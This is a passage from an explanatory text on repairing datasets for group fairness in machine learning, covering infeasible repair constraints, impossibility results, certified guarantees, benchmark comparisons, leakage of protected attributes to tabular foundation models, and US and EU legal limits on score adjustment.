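Failure to find a solution does not always prove that none exists. A solver for non-convex problems may stop at a point where no small change helps, even though a solution exists elsewhere. The fast search method in *Unbiased Binning* can also miss a solution, although Asudeh and colleagues state that none exists when the search fails. The method looks for a valid boundary near the middle of the data and then divides each side in the same way. Suppose the goal is four balanced bins, and the members of two groups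 alternate in the first six places, followed by five people from one group and five from the other. Boundaries after the second, fourth and sixth person solve the problem. But the search first picks the boundary after the sixth person, then fails because the last ten people cannot be divided into two balanced bins. For exact balance, counting the candidate boundaries correctly determines whether a solution exists.

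A valid proof that no repair can meet the target also covers only the changes that the user allowed. *Fairness-guided SMT-based Rectification of Decision Trees and Random Forests* (Zhang, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2020) repairs decision trees instead of data. Each path through a tree leads to a decision for one type of applicant. A solver looks for decisions to reverse that would bring the groups' approval rates close enough while changing the outcome for few applicants. If no combination works, the program splits the paths into narrower types of applicant and tries again. If that also fails, it relaxes the limit on changed outcomes. Without such a limit, approving everyone is always a trivial solution. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the smallest number of changes calculated in advance may be unreachable, because it can include fractions of a person.

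### Finding the constraints in conflict

When a solver gives no usable proof, a user can find a conflict by elimination:

1. Remove one constraint and solve again.
2. If the problem is still infeasible, leave that constraint out. If it becomes feasible, put the constraint back.
3. Repeat for every other constraint.

The remaining constraints form a minimal conflict, since removing any one of them would resolve it. Finding this conflict among 20 constraints takes 20 runs. A large problem may contain several separate conflicts, so the user has to check again after fixing one. The method also needs a solver that can reliably distinguish an infeasible problem from a difficult one.

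Another approach is to allow every constraint to be violated, give each violation a weight, and minimise the weighted total. The solution shows how far to relax each constraint, but it depends on the weights. A user has to decide, for example, whether an extra 0.01 of correlation with A is worse than an extra point of movement.

Some conflicts can also be traced to particular records. Zhao, Han and Wan (2026), in *Topology-Aware Subset Repair via Entropy-Guided Density and Graph Decomposition*, clean databases with rules such as "people with the same experience have the same salary". They link any two records that together break a rule, and handle each connected cluster separately. In their example of ten employees, every record conflicts with at least one other, and deleting six leaves a consistent set. A missed fairness target can't be traced to a pair of records, because a correlation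 depends on all the records at once. But a selective repair that treats each department separately can similarly report which department has no solution.

### Relaxing, dropping, collecting or stopping

The least drastic remedy is to relax one of the constraints. The table shows how far each would have to be relaxed to meet a target correlation of 0.1.

| Conflict | Relax the preservation constraint | Or relax the target |
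|---|---|---|
| Keep a correlation of 0.9 with Z, which has 0.6 with A | Let the 0.9 fall to 0.86 | 0.19 |
| Move no score more than 2 points, with a standard deviation of 10 | Raise the cap to about 4.6 points | 0.34 |

Relaxing the preservation constraint is clearly better in the first row. A loss of 0.04 in the correlation with Z would hardly matter to most users. But if scores are normally distributed and a lender approves half of all applicants, a correlation of 0.19 with the group gives a disparate impact ratio of about 0.73. The choice is harder in the second row because a cap may reflect a promise to the people in the data.

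The first conflict also disappears if the repair may change Z, because two columns can each have a correlation of 0.1 with A and still have a correlation of 0.9 with each other. If Z has to stay as it is because it is a legitimate qualification, conditional independence given Z would be a more consistent target. It makes little sense to accept the link between Z and A but demand that a column almost identical to Z have no such link.

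Dropping X is reasonable when another column carries nearly the same information, but that column's link with A remains. Dropping Z removes the constraint and one of the proxies, but also loses whatever else Z contributes to prediction.

Collecting more data helps with empty cells, small groups and gaps between the groups' ranges, provided that the missing kinds of people exist. It does not help with the correlation bound or the cap on movement if the new records follow the same pattern as the old ones. For example, if a bank's groups really differ by 10 points, the bank will find the same gap in a dataset ten times as large.

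The last option is not to release a repaired dataset. An organisation that controls the model can still change the model's decisions directly. One that doesn't can publish the original data, along with the size of the disparity and the reason no acceptable repair exists. Even a repair that meets its target cannot guarantee fair decisions in every later use of the data, and publishing one that misses its target without saying so would also give users false assurance.

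## Training and using models on repaired data

A model trained on repaired data can still treat groups unequally, even if the repair met its target. Later users may apply the model to different people or train it for a purpose the publisher never considered. Some models can also recover A from traces the repair leaves in the data.

### When the population changes

*Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that no repair fixed in advance can guarantee demographic parity for every population. The paper studies representations, which are fixed rules for converting a person's record into a model's inputs.

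Only a repair that makes everyone look identical can guarantee parity. Any repair that leaves two people distinguishable permits a decision rule that does not give everyone the same answer. Such a rule must accept someone in one group and reject someone in the other, because if it treats all members of one group alike, someone in the other group must get the opposite answer. In a population where half the people have the accepted person's record and half have the rejected person's, one group has a selection rate of 100% and the other has a rate of 0%.

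That population is extreme, but small changes in the applicant pool can also cause disparate impact. In the running example, full removal gives both groups a mean score of 50 and a standard deviation of 8.7. Suppose a new branch attracts stronger applicants from the first group, whose repaired scores average 53. With a cutoff of 50, the lender approves 64% of them and 50% of the second group. The disparate impact ratio is 0.79, below the 0.8 required by the four-fifths rule.

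Lechner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a training set of 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a bank branch with 80 and 37 applicants from those groups. But after a full repair, a change in group sizes alone doesn't break parity, because each group's selection rate stays the same if the distribution of its scores does. Parity fails only when the mix of applicants changes differently in the two groups.

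### When the task changes

Another of their theorems concerns equalised odds, which requires the groups to have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Suppose one user of a dataset predicts who will repay a loan, and another predicts who will make an insurance claim. No repair can allow perfect predictions for both tasks and also guarantee equalised odds for every decision rule, unless the groups have the same repayment rate and the same claim rate. (The theorem also needs an exception for tasks that are exact opposites, which its statement omits.)

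Each group consists of people who will only repay, only claim, do both or do neither. If the data allow perfect prediction of claims, a malicious lender could approve exactly the people who will claim. For that lender to satisfy equalised odds, the groups must have the same ratio of "only claim" to "neither" and of "only repay" to "both". An insurer that used the repayment predictions would also need the groups to have the same ratio of "only repay" to "neither". These three ratios fix the shares of all four types, so both groups must have the same mix.

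The theorem covers users who deliberately choose an unfair rule. A lender that predicted repayment perfectly and used those predictions would satisfy equalised odds, because it would make no errors in either group. The result is therefore a greater concern with hostile users than with developers who aim for accuracy.

Lechner and colleagues also prove that a column's effect on fairness depends on the other columns. For example, suppose a bank wrongly approves 10 of 100 risky men and 10 of 100 risky women. Adding a column that identifies the risky men would correct only the errors among men, creating a 10-percentage-point gap in error rates. If the bank had made errors only among men, the same column would close a gap. Checking each column separately cannot distinguish these cases.

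### Guarantees for a known population

Lechner and colleagues accept that a repair can guarantee demographic parity if its designer knows the population it will be used on. In this situation, *FARE* (2022) gives the publisher of a representation a certified upper bound on the parity gap of any classifier that others train on the published data.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, let the user choose both the largest permitted gap in selection rates, ε, and the confidence level. The method works as follows:

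1. Split the data into two parts and learn a repair from the first.
2. Train an adversary, a model that tries to predict A from the repaired records.
3. Run the adversary on the second part and calculate a confidence interval for the gap between the groups in its predictions.
4. Release the repair if the whole interval lies within ε of zero. Otherwise, report that there is no solution.

The adversary stands in for the worst possible user, whose predictions would have the largest covariance with A and therefore the largest gap.

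Whether a repair passes can depend on the sample size. Suppose the adversary makes positive predictions for about half the people, with a gap of 5 percentage points between the groups. With 1,000 people from each group, the upper limit of a 95% interval for the gap is about 9.4 points, so the repair passes at ε = 0.1. With 100 from each group, the limit is about 19 points and the repair fails.

In tests on three real datasets, six other methods either exceeded the permitted gap at least 10% of the time or predicted less accurately. But the guarantee assumes that future records come from the same distribution and that no other model could find a larger gap than the adversary did. The confidence interval accounts for chance variation in the test sample but not for a poorly trained adversary.

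### Guarantees for tasks that the data predict well

Parity also does not ensure that equally qualified men and women are treated alike. Suppose half of the men and half of the women are qualified for a job. A feature is 1 for qualified men and unqualified women, and 0 for everyone else. Half of each sex has a 1, so the feature is independent of sex. Yet a firm that hires everyone with a 1 hires all the qualified men and none of the qualified women.

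*Fair Representation* (Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli, 2021) rules out such cases by restricting the tasks. A representation is α-fair if the total variation distance between the groups is at most α. It is β-discriminative for a task if the distance between people with positive labels and people with negative labels is at least 1 − β, so the data predict the label well when β is small.

They prove that seven measures of unfairness, including the gaps in selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates, cannot exceed a constant times the larger of α and β. The constant depends on the group sizes and base rates, and a linear programme gives the exact limit for each measure. In the hiring example, the feature predicts qualification no better than chance, so β is 1 and the result gives no useful guarantee.

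If the base rates differ, α and β cannot both be zero, because predictions that are independent of A cannot all be correct.

Many human outcomes are hard to predict, and developers build models for them anyway. Shen and colleagues are therefore optimistic in arguing that poorly predicted tasks matter less because nobody is likely to deploy an inaccurate model. If the best possible model had a balanced accuracy (one minus the balanced error rate) of 73%, β would be 0.54 and the guarantee would be weak. The guarantee also assumes that the population stays the same, so it does not contradict the impossibility theorem for changing populations.

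### Repairing for one task

A publisher who knows what task the data will be used for may not have to remove every link with A. Limiting the HGR correlation between the features and A also limits the correlation between any model's output and A, but Sohn and colleagues argue that this can destroy information unnecessarily. For example, shoe size reveals sex but would add little to a model of loan repayment. A repair that makes all columns independent of sex has to change the shoe size column, whereas a repair for repayment models could leave it unchanged.

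Their method chooses the repaired features X′ and labels Y′ to

- minimise L(Y′, h(X′)) + λ · HGR(h(X′), A)
- subject to limits on how far X′ and Y′ may move from X and Y.

L is the prediction error, and h is the model that minimises it on the repaired data. Since h changes whenever the repair does, the method trains three neural networks together:

1. The first repairs the records, using A as one of its inputs.
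2. The second, h, learns to predict Y′ from X′, without A and without any fairness penalty.
3. The third estimates how strongly the predictions of h depend on A.

The first network then adjusts the repair to reduce both the error and the dependence, and the cycle repeats. Because h has no fairness penalty, the repair alone must reduce the dependence, as it must when later users train ordinary models.

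Sohn and colleagues prove bounds on how much of the improvement carries over to other models. The bounds require that h come from a class broad enough to include the later models and that predictions change gradually with the features. Decision trees may not meet the second condition because their predictions jump at each split.

In tests on Adult and two census datasets, the method generally gave slightly better trade-offs between AUC and fairness than four other repairs across five types of model. Reweighing did well with boosted trees but worse with the other models. Methods that constrain the model during training did slightly better than the repair. In one dataset, where the task was to predict who had public health insurance and disability was the protected attribute, the strongest repair lowered the AUC of a random forest from 0.727 to 0.678.

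Allowing the repair to change labels raised the forest's AUC on the same data to as much as 0.816. But this score measures how well the model predicted the altered labels, so it is not evidence that the model better predicted who really had insurance.

In a test on photographs of faces, a model classified 39.7% of men and 53.1% of women as smiling before the repair, and 42.7% of men and 51.1% of women afterwards. In the examples shown, the repair made men smile more and women smile less, so it reduced the gap by altering the smiles that the model was supposed to recognise.

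Another test, on hair colour, compared the method of Sohn and colleagues with FAAP, which adapts images to one fixed model. FAAP made that model fairer, but a smaller model trained on the same images was no fairer than before. Sohn and colleagues' method reduced the smaller model's score for unequal error rates from 0.342 to about 0.11, while its AUC fell only from 0.981 to 0.973. Retraining h throughout the repair therefore seems to matter if others will train their own models.

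The narrow target also leaves other uses unprotected. For example, an employer might use shoe size from the loan data to select warehouse workers, and the repair would have left the link between shoe size and sex intact.

### Comparing repair methods on the same data

*Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) introduces FairPrep, a benchmark for comparing repair methods under the same conditions. FairPrep measures the data before and after a repair, then trains a model on each version. The table shows the disparate impact ratio of the labels in three datasets.

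| Method | Adult | COMPAS | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Reweighing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Learning fair representations | 0.60 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Quantile repair | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Optimized Pre-processing | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

Reweighing reaches a ratio of 1.00 by construction. Learning fair representations also reaches 1.00 on the German credit data, but only by giving all 1,000 people a positive label. On COMPAS, it cuts the number of positive labels from 2,795 to 161 without improving the ratio.

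Oldfield and colleagues conclude that quantile repair has limited effect on its own. The table cannot support this, because quantile repair changes features, while the ratio depends only on labels. A model trained on the repaired features could still make fairer predictions.

Their published results for trained models cover only logistic regression on Adult, with and without reweighing. They varied the cutoff for a positive prediction from 0.01 to 0.99. Reweighing brought most measures of unfairness closer to zero across this range, while balanced accuracy stayed similar. These results are encouraging for reweighing, but they don't show how the four methods compare.

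### Predicting depression in four populations

Dang, Cascarano and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction*, provide a broader test of trained models. They used four groups of people:

| Study | People | Population |
|---|---|---|
| LONGSCAN | 911 | US children with varying exposure to maltreatment, assessed at 18 |
| FUUS | 4,184 | French university students |
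| NHANES | 36,259 | A sample of the US population |
| UK Biobank | 461,033 | UK adults without depression at the start |

Unfairness was measured by the largest difference in true positive rates between groups, because missing a case of depression can leave someone without treatment. Before any correction, logistic regression identified depressed women more often than depressed men. The difference was 41 percentage points in LONGSCAN, 17 in NHANES and 11 in UK Biobank.

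The study compared five corrections in 32 combinations of dataset, protected attribute and model type. It ranked the corrections by a score that combines balanced accuracy with the gap in true positive rates.

| Correction | Times ranked best |
|---|---|
| Separate cutoffs for disadvantaged groups | 18 |
| Reweighing | 12 |
| Quantile repair | 1 |
| Adjusting predictions to equalise error rates | 1 |
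| Deleting the protected attribute | 0 |

In NHANES, for instance, reweighing reduced the gap between income groups from 25 points to 9. Quantile repair ranked best only once, but the count does not show how narrowly it lost. Dang and colleagues report that quantile repair generally improved fairness substantially without reducing accuracy. It was also at a disadvantage in the ranking because it aims to equalize feature distributions, while the study measured true positive rates.

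The ranking depends on the score, which gives accuracy more weight than fairness. For a model with a balanced accuracy of 72%, reducing the gap from 20 points to 5 offsets a loss of only about 2.5 points of accuracy. The researchers also developed the winning method themselves. It lowers the cutoff for disadvantaged groups, which finds more cases but produces more false alarms. Each prediction also requires knowing the patient's group.

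Correcting for one attribute frequently increased unfairness for another. In LONGSCAN, every correction for sex also significantly reduced balanced accuracy, which Dang and colleagues attribute to the small sample.

### When the repair reveals the group

Subtracting a different amount from each group can leave a trace, such as different decimals, that identifies the group. Kenfack and colleagues tested how this affects tabular foundation models, which learn general patterns from many datasets in advance. The user supplies labelled records as examples, and the model predicts new cases without further training.

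They applied the Correlation Remover at full strength to eight datasets, five of which come from 2018 census records for Alabama. The protected attribute is race for diabetes, age for German credit and sex for the others. The table gives results for the TabPFN model. The gap is the difference in positive prediction rates between groups, in percentage points. The last three columns show how often the model correctly predicted A.

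| Dataset | Gap, no repair | Gap, all records repaired | A predicted, no repair | A predicted, all repaired | A predicted, only examples repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 14.2 | 26.8 | 77% | 100% | 54% |
| Employment | 1.1 | 3.9 | 64% | 100% | 53% |
| Public insurance | 1.8 | 1.6 | 91% | 100% | 58% |
| Commuting time | 9.8 | 9.8 | 76% | 100% | 54% |
| Moving house | 2.3 | 6.3 | 68% | 100% | 49% |
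| Diabetes | 1.7 | 1.3 | 80% | 100% | 68% |
| German credit | 5.1 | 11.8 | 73% | 100% | 38% |
| Face attributes | 14.5 | 13.2 | 85% | 100% | 55% |

When both the training examples and the new records were repaired, the model could identify everyone's group in all eight datasets. A model that knows the group can also undo the subtraction, so it effectively has the original features plus the group. The gap clearly grew in four datasets and changed little in the other four, possibly because knowing the group helps more with some predictions than with others.

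Repairing only the labelled examples removed most of the leak. The trace remained in the examples but not in the new records, so the model could no longer use it to identify the new records' groups. On the income data, this also made predictions fairer than no repair, for both TabPFN and a second model, TabICL. Kenfack and colleagues recommend this approach but show its effect on fairness only for the income data.

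Repairing only the training data can stop a model from giving proxies extra weight because they reveal the group, but it does not remove the difference between the new applicants' scores. In the running example, a lender might learn a cutoff of 50 from repaired scores and apply it to unrepaired applicants, whose group means are still 55 and 45. The lender would approve 72% of one group and 28% of the other, the same rates as before any repair.

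Kenfack and colleagues got better results by selecting examples instead of changing them. They trained a separate model to predict A and kept only the records for which it could not rule out either group with 95% confidence. On the income data, the gap fell from 14.2 to 8.9 points, and accuracy fell from 80.8% to 80.1%. On the public insurance data, however, the gap rose slightly and accuracy fell by about three points.

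### Repairing new applicants' records

A model trained on repaired features usually needs new records converted to the same form. The Correlation Remover, quantile repair and the methods of Luo and colleagues and Sohn and colleagues all use the protected attribute A to convert a record. A lender that is not allowed to ask about race therefore cannot use them to repair applicants' records with respect to race. An outside user also needs the publisher's conversion rule.

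Reweighting and relabelling avoid this requirement because they change only the training data. LEACE, group-blind transport and the representations of Shen and colleagues also avoid it, since they convert new records without using A.

### US law on adjusting test scores

US employment law prohibits some repairs even when the employer knows A. Section 703(l) of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which Congress added in 1991, bars employers from adjusting scores, using different cutoffs or otherwise altering the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

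The ban was a response to "race norming", in which the US Employment Service of the 1980s converted job seekers' aptitude test scores into percentile ranks within racial groups before referring the job seekers to employers. Quantile repair also starts by ranking scores within groups, so an employer that repaired applicants' test scores this way would appear to break the law. The section makes no exception for correcting bias. Separate cutoffs, which did best in the depression study, would raise the same problem in hiring.

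Section 703(l) does not mention training data. An employer could reweight past records and then score all new applicants by the same formula, without adjusting anyone's test result by group. This is probably safer, but Title VII also prohibits treating people differently because of race or sex. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of racial disparities. The city lacked strong evidence that using the results would make it liable for disparate impact. The ruling does not settle whether an employer may repair training data to prevent a disparity.

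The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion on disparate impact left the ban on score adjustment in place.

### EU law on using sensitive data

In the European Union, the main obstacle is often permission to process A at all. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of special categories of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk AI systems to process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must

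- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective enough;
- limit access and reuse, and protect the data with measures such as pseudonymisation;
- keep the data from other parties;
- delete the data after correcting the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- record why the processing was necessary.

These conditions suit a single repair of training data better than a method that needs every future applicant's ethnicity. They also make it harder to share a repaired dataset, because the publisher could not rely on Article 10(5) to include the sensitive column. Recipients without that column could not check the repair or apply the same conversion to new records. Permission to process the data does not authorise treating individuals differently, which EU equality law may still prohibit.

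The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most of its rules on high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these rules and extending the permission in Article 10(5) to other AI systems and models. A developer therefore has to check the current wording and starting date before relying on that permission.
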